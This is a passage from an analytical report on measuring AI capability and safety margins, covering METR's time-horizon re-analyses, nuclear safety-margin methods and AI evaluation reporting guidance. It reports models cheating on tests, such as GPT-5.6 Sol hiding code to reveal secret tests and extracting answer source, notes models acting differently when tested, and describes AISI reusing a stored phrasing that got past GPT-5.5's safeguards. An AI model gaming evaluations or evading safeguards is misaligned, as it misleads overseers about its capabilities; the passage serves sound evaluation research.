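The choices interact strongly. On all tasks, a common slope alone lowers the standard estimate by 30%, and the noise correction alone lowers it by 36%. With both, the estimate is 7.9 hours, slightly more than with only the noise correction, because both changes deal with much the same problem. Multiplying the two separate reductions would have given 5.3 hours. Once METR corrects for noise, the four curves agree to within about an hour on all tasks and half an hour on private ones. The choice of tasks still changes the estimate by around two hours.

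METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give results inside the confidence interval, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The table is consistent with both conclusions, although the lowest results are only just above the interval's lower bound of 5 hours. But the interval does not show that the other 15 results are all below the published estimate of 12 hours. Most of the interval is above that estimate.

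At the 50% level, the base case overstates what the model can do, which is the safer error for a limit on dangerous capability. At the 80% level, the base case understates it, since alternative curves raise recent models' horizons by up to 100%. A regulator would therefore find the re-analysis reassuring if its limit used the 50% horizon, but worrying if it used the 80% horizon.

### Better results, shorter horizon

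METR also found that improving a model's results can lower the time horizon estimated from a fitted curve. When it replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The cause is the way the formula treats very easy tasks. Language models occasionally fail trivial tasks, perhaps through carelessness. A steep curve predicts nearly 100% success on tasks of a minute or two, so even a few failures there count heavily against it. METR notes that achieving 90% on a group of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% can be enough to change the fit. The result is a shallower curve, which predicts a few failures on easy tasks but also declines more slowly on hard ones. Because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end, it stays above 50% out to longer task lengths.

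The curve can be steeper without the failures on short tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over 2 hours, and the slope implied by the two new horizons rises from 0.6 to about 0.9. The new curve predicts more successes than the old one on tasks of up to roughly five hours and fewer on longer tasks.

Opus 4.6 would be over a 10-hour limit with the original results and under it with the improved results. A margin based on this number could therefore grow because the model had become more capable. METR saw a substantial reduction only for Opus 4.6, so the problem mostly affects models near the end of the available range, which are the models that most interest developers and regulators.

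The two-parameter formula also ties the 80% horizon to the 50% one. In a discussion of the measure's limits published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors says that a flexible curve would be better but that the suite has too few tasks to fit one. Measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the tasks made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

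### New tasks and new software

METR had already repeated part of its evaluation in January 2026, when it released version 1.1 of the test suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect.

The time horizons of some models changed a good deal. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. The horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, and that of a later version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but the later GPT-4's new estimate is below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

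Readers couldn't tell from the two sets of published results alone whether the tasks or the software had caused these changes. METR ran three models on each version of the suite with each set of software, in a small factorial design. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
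| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the time horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. METR attributes most of the changes in its published horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and relatively little to the software.

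The confidence intervals are a poor test of whether the software matters. They allow for the chance of drawing a different set of tasks, but both packages ran the same tasks, so a real difference between the packages could easily fall within the intervals. METR therefore compared the scores task by task on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three models compared showed no significant difference. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts.

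This is better evidence about the harness than the SafetyRepro case study, but it covers only five models, and the same organisation configured both packages. Two independent teams would probably have made choices that differed more.

The new tasks also made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. METR believes the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it updated the pool without rigid inclusion criteria. A limit stated as a time horizon is therefore incomplete without the version of the task suite, because 200 minutes on one version may be 140 on another.

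### Checks by other analysts

Other analysts have disputed choices that METR made before it ran any model, including how to treat people who tried a task and failed. METR leaves out these failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Including them would make tasks look longer, since someone who gives up after four hours would have needed more than four hours to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The post is pseudonymous, and its writer says AI wrote practically all the code. If that increase applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be 15 to 18 hours, so at least one reasonable alternative would raise the headline figure.

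ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates. Random errors widened the intervals by only 14%, because they partly cancel over many tasks. A systematic error would have a larger effect because it doesn't cancel. If METR's test takers were all faster or slower than the right comparison group by the typical difference between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is realistic, since METR's author acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hired. Using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would also raise the average by about 25%.

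The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This is not surprising, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. METR's change of tasks moved the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, which suggests that the trend is less sensitive to how analysts measure human times than to which tasks they use. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Correcting for this bias could change the doubling time too, but the public data can't be used to check for it.

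A reliable trend is more useful for predicting when models will reach a limit than for judging whether one model is below it. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error in the level shifts the predicted date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time had hardly any relation to difficulty for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well.

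Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's time horizon is 3 minutes and the limit is 30, the margin appears to be tenfold, but a small improvement in the model could use up most of it. Fithian recommends reading every time horizon together with plots that show how well the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty for AI.

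### When the model cheats

The largest disagreement in METR's results comes from the rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats. The standard rule counts these runs as failures. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide which to re-score.

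How cheating was counted made little difference to the results while cheating was rare. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The article is labelled as AI-generated and describes preliminary results, so these figures are less certain than METR's own.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules.

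| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. This gap is far bigger than any that the curves or corrections produced for Opus 4.6. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

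The three rules rest on different assumptions about whether the model would have solved the task without cheating, which nobody observed. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it never would have, and counting it as success assumes that it always would have. Excluding the attempts assumes that they are similar to the remaining ones, which is hard to believe if models cheat mostly on tasks they find difficult. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

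The true horizon probably lies between the first and last estimates. They aren't strict bounds, though, because the check on short tasks showed that the fitted horizon can fall when results improve. To narrow the gap, METR would have to repair the faults that the model exploited and run those tasks again, because more analysis of the same runs can't narrow it.

How to score cheating also depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether the model can replace an engineer on a 12-hour task shouldn't count a stolen answer as success. For a limit on dangerous capability, counting every cheating attempt as failure could understate what the model can do, since it may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. In a security test, finding a hidden weakness in the environment may be part of the capability the limit covers.

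METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The effect of the scoring rule on the horizon would then depend on both. If a firmer instruction stopped the cheating, the three rules would give the same horizon. An evaluator could test this by running only a few of the affected tasks with different instructions.

Despite these results, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The reasoning may well be sound, but it depends on evidence that outsiders can't check in the same way. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, although METR says it did not change any conclusions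 because of the review.

### Models beyond the end of the scale

Re-analysis also becomes less useful as models become too capable for the tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and counts only five tasks of that length among the suite's 228. Results in this range therefore depend on a few tasks, many of which have no measured human time. When METR released version 1.1, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

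METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix on how task difficulty was estimated. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

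Some of the new tasks require judgement, and models did much worse on them than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider a single one useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models would have much shorter horizons on a suite with many such tasks than on one made up of programming problems. METR had already reported similar differences between fields, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

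No choice of curve or noise correction has an effect nearly that large. A decision-maker therefore has to ask whether the tasks resemble the danger the limit is meant to prevent before asking how precisely METR has measured the horizon.

### Joint tests by safety institutes

METR made most of these comparisons itself, while national AI safety institutes have tested together, starting with a pilot in 2024. Their third joint exercise covered AI agents, and in 2026 the institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a joint test with two independently built environments.

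Having two teams build the environment separately protects against faults that one team would miss. A scoring error or a misleading tool description in one environment is unlikely to appear in the same form in the other. If a system has a similar failure rate in both, the result probably doesn't depend on either team's code. Both results could still be wrong in the same way if the teams share a mistaken idea of what counts as unsafe.

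Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a second environment usually has its own tasks, tools, prompts and scoring. Suppose the invented assistant from earlier sections failed in 2% of cases in one environment and 9% in the other. The difference could come from longer conversations, a stricter judge or a tool that works differently. To find the cause, the institutes could first have each one's judge score the other's saved transcripts, which would separate the effect of scoring from the effect of the assistant's behaviour without any new runs. They could then run one institute's tasks with the other's tools to see how much of the remaining gap comes from the tools.

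## How nuclear safety analysis moved beyond the conservative base case

Reactor engineers have used a base case, sweeps, fitted surfaces and random sampling to estimate how hot the fuel gets if a reactor loses its cooling water. The US rule for this calculation dates from January 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has since changed the rule and publicly explained why. Some of its reasons also apply to AI evaluation, although reactor analysts have physical theory and experiments that AI evaluators lack.

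### How hot the cladding gets

A reactor's uranium fuel pellets sit inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel until the emergency cooling system refills the core. The cladding temperature can peak first while the water escapes ("blowdown") and again while new water rises around the fuel ("reflood").

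The highest calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Other limits cover cladding oxidation and the hydrogen it produces. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) describes the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for the real aim, which was to keep the core in a shape that water can still cool.

Engineers calculate the temperature with a computer simulation, which they call a code, because they cannot break the main pipe of a working power station to measure it.

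### Pessimism as a rule

At first the rule allowed only one kind of calculation, described in Appendix K. According to an NRC paper on decay heat, the appendix contains about 40 required and acceptable features. For instance, analysts had to assume that the reactor had been running continuously at at least 1.02 times its licensed power, which eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* still requires. They also had to add 20% to the standard estimate of decay heat. This produced a conservative base case, a single, deliberately overestimated result to compare with the limit.

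This approach is sensible when engineers know little about a system. It needs no probabilities, and a regulator can check whether the analyst followed the instructions. But the result doesn't estimate what would happen in an accident. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* made this point in 1977 and added that nobody had quantified how conservative the licensing calculation was.

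*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an early test of how much the pessimistic licensing assumptions raised calculated temperatures. Analysts started from a calculation that used the licensing assumptions, then removed five of the pessimistic assumptions in turn. The peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700 °F, while the peak during blowdown hardly changed. A plant with a calculated reflood peak of 2,150 °F would therefore appear to have a margin of 50 °F, though a more realistic calculation might give a margin of 750 °F.

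The study can't show how much each assumption contributed on its own. The analysts first removed the one about the heat released when hot cladding reacts with steam, a reaction that speeds up as the temperature rises. That assumption probably accounted for more of the 700 °F than it would have if they had removed it last, after the other changes had cooled the cladding.

The hidden margin was expensive. The NRC estimated in the Federal Register (1988) that a 5% power increase would save a plant between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy over time. The restrictions could also make other accidents more likely. Fuel designers can protect the reactor vessel from radiation damage by moving power away from its wall, but this raises the power elsewhere in the core, possibly above the limit set by the pessimistic calculation.

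### The change of 1988

In 1983, as an interim step, the NRC let the industry use statistical analysis to relax some assumptions, but not the ones that Appendix K required. In September 1988 it allowed fully realistic calculations, which engineers call "best-estimate" calculations. Applicants who used them had to estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the NRC's staff accepted 95% as high enough, mainly because engineers already used that level for similar problems.

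One member of the public objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors cover uncertainty, so it was appropriate to adjust them once research had reduced that uncertainty. This is a good argument for reactors, where the research included years of experiments on cooling, but it does not support an AI developer who wants a smaller margin merely because the old one was expensive.

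Of the 21 commenters who addressed whether to keep Appendix K, 17 wanted it to remain available indefinitely. The NRC agreed, partly because a large pipe break is so unlikely that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. Both methods are still allowed in 2026.

### Ranking, running, fitting and sampling

To show that the new route was practical, the NRC assembled a group to develop and demonstrate a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). The group's members came from the NRC, national laboratories and universities, with none from industry (Carlson 2003, *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*). The full report on the method came out in December 1989.

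CSAU has 14 steps. The analysts specify one accident in one type of plant, and experts rank the physical processes by how strongly they affect the result. The analysts then freeze the code so that nobody can change it during the analysis, and check that it can represent the important processes. They compare it with experiments to set a range for each uncertain input. Finally, they run the code across those ranges and combine the uncertainties into one statement.

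The demonstration covered a large break in a Westinghouse reactor. For the blowdown peak, the group reduced the uncertain inputs to seven, including how well the fuel conducts heat and how quickly water leaves through the break. It gave each input a uniform distribution because the experimental data did not support any other shape. Of the 184 calculated temperatures, 22 came from changing one input, 98 from changing two, 57 from changing three and 7 from changing four. A one-at-a-time sweep would have left out the 88% that came from changing inputs together. The group fitted response surfaces to the results and sampled those surfaces 50,000 times.

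Some effects were too expensive to include or missing from the code. The group estimated these separately and added them as "biases", in °F.

| Stage of the accident | Mean peak | 95th percentile | Biases added | 95th percentile with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | 1,162 | 1,447 | 110 | 1,557 |
| First reflood peak | 978 | 1,399 | 84 | 1,483 |
| Second reflood peak | 758 | 1,336 | 236 | 1,572 |

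The final figure of 1,572 °F is 628 °F below the limit. It comes from the second reflood peak, which was the coolest of the three before the biases were added. The largest part of that peak's bias, 160 °F, accounted for a programming error that made the code's heat-transfer calculation too optimistic. Another 106 °F accounted for the code's poor treatment of steam that obstructs the incoming water, and the other three corrections totaled −30 °F. With only the sampled uncertainty, the group would have reported a result 125 °F lower and identified the wrong stage as the most dangerous.

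One dissenter, commenting in an NRC advisory committee document, doubted that CSAU had measured the uncertainty. The dissenter objected that developers "mature" their codes by comparing them with experiments, so the remaining error in other circumstances is unknown. People want to know the chance that the real temperature would be 100 °F above the prediction, and the dissenter argued that "CSAU contributes little to it". AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer has used a public benchmark to improve a model, because a good score there may be weak evidence of how the model performs on other tasks.

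CSAU also depends on choosing the right inputs. *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU* (2011) says that a plant simulation can have up to about 100,000 input parameters, but analysts vary only several tens in practice. If the experts rank an input as unimportant, the response surface omits it, even if it matters for safety.

### From a fitted surface to random runs

By 2010, two major reactor vendors, AREVA and Westinghouse, had kept the early steps of CSAU but replaced the fitted surface with the random sampling described earlier under Wilks's formula, according to *Response Surface Modeling of a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident* (French, 2010). They reported the highest temperature from a fixed number of runs. AREVA used 59 runs, and Westinghouse used 124 because it wanted to cover two measures of oxidation as well as the temperature.

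The main advantage is that the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of inputs. French's calculation had 14 uncertain inputs, so testing every combination of two levels of each input would have taken 16,384 runs. French instead used 150 runs to fit a second-order formula, which has 120 coefficients when it includes all the two-way interactions.

The formula matched those runs to within about 150 °F, but its errors on 24 new runs reached about 225 °F, which was to be expected with only 30 more runs than coefficients. Sampling the formula gave a 95th percentile of 1,821 °F, and adding 225 °F for the errors raised it to 2,046 °F. This correction reduced the apparent margin by more than half. Direct sampling doesn't need it because every reported temperature comes from the code itself.

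French then simulated 1,000 safety analyses of each size to see how often the highest result would fall below the true 95th percentile.

| Runs in each analysis | Analyses that fell short | Number expected | Largest shortfall (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 37 | 48 | 86 |
| 124 | 4 | 2 | 25 |

These simulated runs came from the fitted surface, so they check the statistics of the method, not the accuracy of the code. Across the simulations, the highest of 59 results had a standard deviation of about 90 °F, so two analysts with the same plant and assumptions could easily report temperatures 100 °F apart by chance. An applicant who ran two sets of 59 and submitted the lower maximum would raise the chance of falling short from about 5% to 9.5%. The analyst therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and report every set.

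Direct sampling also explains less than a surface does. French's surface showed that the size of the break mattered most. The list of 59 results doesn't make this obvious, and neither do the inputs to the hottest run, since each was drawn at random. French notes that regulators often asked for those inputs anyway, because earlier methods had produced a meaningful worst case.

It is harder to decide whether a percentile should cover all break sizes or only the worst one. The analysis gave every size in the range the same weight, although experts consulted by the NRC judged the largest breaks to be rarer. French points out that using the experts' estimates would substantially reduce the calculated temperature. The fuel would still get just as hot in a large break, because only the weight given to that break would change. The NRC's 1989 guidance instead lets an applicant find the worst break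 first and calculate the 95% value for that break alone, provided that the uncertainty calculated for it also covers the other breaks. An AI evaluator has the same choice with a setting such as conversation length, and should follow the guidance if an adversary can choose that setting.

### Why pessimistic assumptions don't simply add up

Each assumption in Appendix K was supposed to raise the calculated temperature or at least not lower it. But later research showed that the Dougall-Rohsenow formula, one of the heat-transfer formulas the appendix listed as acceptable, overstated the cooling under certain conditions.

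The NRC removed the formula from the list but let companies keep using it in calculations that it had already approved, because comparisons with realistic codes had shown that those calculations were still conservative overall. If later changes to a calculation lowered its peak temperature by 50 °F or more, the company could no longer use the formula where it was optimistic. This was a reasonable decision, but the NRC could make it only because somebody had done the realistic calculation, since the pessimistic total alone was not evidence that the calculation was safe.

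Pessimistic assumptions can also contradict each other. The power distribution is most demanding when fuel is new, while decay heat is greatest near the end of the fuel's life. Under the 1989 guidance, analysts need not assume both at once. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by combining the longest conversation with a tool that works only in short ones, because no one could use a product that way.

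Evaluators of AI systems often can't tell in advance which setting is the pessimistic one. In the scaffolding study by Gringras, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. An evaluator who chose map-reduce as the pessimistic setting for every model would have made Llama 4 look less sycophantic than it did when answering directly. A conservative base case is therefore a weaker safeguard for AI than it was for reactors, because evaluators usually have to test the alternatives to find out which one is conservative.

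### How far the comparison holds

Reactor codes rest on physical laws such as conservation of mass and energy, and engineers can test parts of the codes separately. In the CSAU work, researchers compared the code with experiments on emergency cooling water in vessels at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full scale. The code predicted too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel at the small scales and too little at full scale. Without the full-scale data, the researchers could have corrected the code in the wrong direction.

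AI evaluators have no comparable theory of how a failure rate changes between a 70-message conversation and a 700-message one. But they have the advantage of being able to run the real system, so they can often find out what happens after 700 messages by holding a conversation that long. The lack of a theory matters most for settings that are too expensive or dangerous to test, such as very large token budgets.

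Reactor inputs also don't react to the analysis. Fuel conducts heat the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, and the size of a pipe break isn't chosen to do the most damage. But an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and an adversary can read the published evaluation and choose a configuration outside its range. Either would violate the 59-run method's assumption that test and real conditions come from the same distribution.

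Several practices still apply to AI evaluation. The NRC expects applicants to justify the range and distribution of each input. Many AI evaluators use whatever levels were convenient, but they could justify their choices with usage records or product specifications. They can also state the percentile and confidence level before the test. Freezing the harness takes little effort, although an outside evaluator may be unable to freeze a model that its provider keeps updating. It is also better to list known defects as separate corrections, as the CSAU group did, than to omit them because they don't fit the statistics. Expert ranking transfers less well because experts have no physical theory to predict that a trivial rewording of a judge's instructions will change the results.

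The NRC's rule on software errors would be particularly useful for AI evaluations. A company must report to the agency within 30 days if the effects of errors and changes on the calculated temperature add up to more than 50 °F, regardless of direction. An error of +40 °F and another of −40 °F therefore count as 80 °F, even though the calculated temperature stays the same. If an AI evaluator fixed two faults in a harness, one that had raised the failure rate by 3 points and one that had lowered it by 3, the reported score would not change. Readers should still know that the harness had contained 6 points of error, because there may be more.

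The 95% figure needs the most caution when applied to AI. For a reactor, the 5% chance of exceeding the limit applies only if a large pipe breaks. If that happened once in 100,000 years of operation (an invented figure), a plant would exceed the limit less than once in 2 million years. For an AI product, the 5% does not depend on a rare event. If 5% of a million daily conversations take place in configurations above the limit, that is 50,000 conversations a day.

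## Reporting standards and the case for one fixed configuration

Nuclear operators calculate their margins under rules that a regulator wrote and can enforce, whereas AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to report. Official guidance for AI evaluators is recent and voluntary. The United States, the European Union and an international network of governments all advise evaluators to disclose the configuration they used, but only the EU's guidance comes close to requiring results from more than one configuration.

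### Disclosing the configuration

NIST released its draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the practices preliminary and asks readers which are already established and which are still emerging.

The draft covers benchmarks that software can run and score. It recommends that evaluators document the settings of a test, quantify the uncertainty of the results and qualify their claims. It discusses sensitivity analysis, but it treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice that high-stakes assessments "may" focus on. An evaluator could follow this advice and still publish results for a single configuration.

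Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to go further and recommend that evaluators report how performance changes when they vary the inputs and the environment. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when a request was reworded. Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. The researchers call these findings preliminary. If later work confirms them, an evaluator can't assume that a more capable model needs testing in fewer configurations.

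The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document and justify the temperature and other sampling controls. It also advises them to report how much reasoning effort the model used, which company served it, and whether safeguards were on or off, and why. The Network recommends giving standard errors or intervals with results, and suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It doesn't ask evaluators to vary any of these settings in the results they publish.

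It does ask them to record every setting they tried while preparing the test, including the ones they discarded. An evaluator who spends a week improving the prompts has already tested a range of settings, though to raise the score rather than to see how much it varies. Publishing that record would take almost no extra work.

The Network also wants evaluators to tune the test on different items from those used for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final run. This prevents an inflated score but reduces precision. With 400 harmful requests, an evaluator might keep 100. Two failures in 100 cases give a measured rate of 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 6%, which is too high to support a claim that the system stays within a 5% limit. The Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator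 with a very large set of items could keep a bigger share for the final run than one with only 400.

The larger problem is that the Network's advice doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The Network points out that many of the practices carry over to agents, but the invented assistant's failure rate measures behaviour, and half of its configurations include tools. An evaluator would need other guidance to judge the assistant's safety margin.

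### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has an explicit provision on safety margins. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission and the AI Board consider it adequate for that purpose (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, which the drafters assumed would come from 5 to 15 companies.

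A company that signs the Code has to define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Before it releases the model, it has to decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **The source of the risk.** The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.
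- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full performance, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- **The safeguards.** Users may get around them or switch them off.

These are good reasons for a margin, and a confidence interval around a base case covers none of them. But the Code doesn't set a size, unit or confidence level for the margin. Companies can even express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be subtracted from a limit. The NRC could set a limit of 2,200 °F and accept a 95% probability of staying below it because engineers agreed on what to measure. AI evaluators don't yet agree on that, so the Code's flexibility is understandable, but two companies could both report an appropriate margin without anyone being able to tell whose is wider.

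The Code is also unclear about ranges. A company's Model Report to the Commission's AI Office has to describe how its scores compare "across the evaluation settings". This seems to assume several settings, but a company that tested only one could say it had nothing to compare. The glossary mentions rerunning a test under different conditions and varying its individual parts, but only as an example of how to show that the results are sound.

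Other clauses effectively require at least two configurations. Testers have to match both the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools and scaffolding of its expected use, and one configuration will rarely do both. The company must also compare the risk when its safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's capabilities.

An evaluator who tests only two configurations can easily miss a problem. If the invented assistant's evaluator treated the system prompt as the safeguard and tested the base case with and without it, the failure rates would be 2.0% and 3.0%. Both are within the limit, but the evaluator would learn nothing about long conversations with tools.

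| Guidance | Disclose the configuration | Test more than one | Quantify uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (draft) | Recommended | Discussed, not required | Recommended |
| International Network | Recommended, setting by setting | Only while preparing the test | Recommended |
| European Commission | Required of companies that sign | Implied by several clauses | Not required, though the margin has to take uncertainty into account |

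Perhaps the most useful clause for a safety margin, though it doesn't mention margins, requires the company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for release would no longer hold. To write that list, the company has to know where its tested range ends. It also has to update the report if, for example, the model gets new tools or more computing power to answer with.

Outsiders may never see the list, because the AI Office receives the full report but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

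### Matching the configuration to the claim

OpenAI instead starts with what the evaluator wants to claim. Its May 2026 playbook separates three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Suitable configuration | What to report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task (strong elicitation) | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build | Harness, tools, budget, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for such a user |
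| One system outperforms another (controlled comparison) | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | All of these, plus cost and known limitations |
| The safeguards hold against a certain attacker (safeguard robustness) | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness and the budget |

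The choice of configuration can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a custom harness that stored a phrasing that got past the safeguards and reused it throughout each conversation. With this harness, they obtained prohibited material on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI supplied. A tester who typed the same queries into a standard harness might have reported that the safeguards worked, which would have been true only of simpler attacks.

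OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected cost is c/p. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, an attacker would pay $500 on average for one success, which is very cheap for some crimes even though the 2% rate sounds reassuring.

For claims about capability and safeguards, the playbook calls for one extreme configuration instead of a range. That is right when an adversary chooses the settings, but readers have to trust that the evaluator found the strongest setup. A list of the weaker setups the evaluator tried would give readers some way to check this.

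OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and using Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, as it suggests, could favour the models its engineers built Codex around. For the invented assistant in ordinary use, what matters is whether the model is inclined to misbehave. OpenAI's suggestion leaves open how to test this, because a harness that supports longer tasks may change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear.

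### The case for one fixed configuration

OpenAI defends fixed setups for comparing models, citing METR's time horizon as its example. METR applies the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting to every model in a batch, with a small set of reusable scaffolds. When it changed its tasks and software in January 2026, it reported the change and retested models. Readers can therefore be more confident that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models.

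Without a fixed configuration, comparisons between versions can mislead. Suppose the assistant's developer tests one version in short conversations and the next in long ones, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. The new version looks worse even if the model hasn't changed. Readers can't correct for this unless someone also tested one of the versions in the other configuration.

A fixed configuration also makes it easier to detect when an update makes the assistant less safe. Suppose an update raises the assistant's base-case failure rate from 2.0% to 3.5%. With 2,000 cases for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so the rise is nearly three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If the same 2,000 cases were split evenly across eight configurations, the base case would get only 250. The standard error would then be about 1.5 points, and the same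 rise could easily be chance.

Some regulation depends on such comparisons. Under the EU Code, a company can skip parts of the process for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, provided the new model scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks. This makes sense only if both models were tested under the same conditions.

Cost is another strong argument for a single configuration. Long runs in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 each. At that price, 100 runs per configuration cost $1,000 for one configuration and $8,000 for eight. Staff time may matter more. OpenAI wants evaluators to check samples of every assessment for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Each of these can appear in one configuration but not another, so testing more configurations means reading more transcripts. The International Network recognises that many outside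 evaluators have little money, and does not specify which practices they should prioritise.

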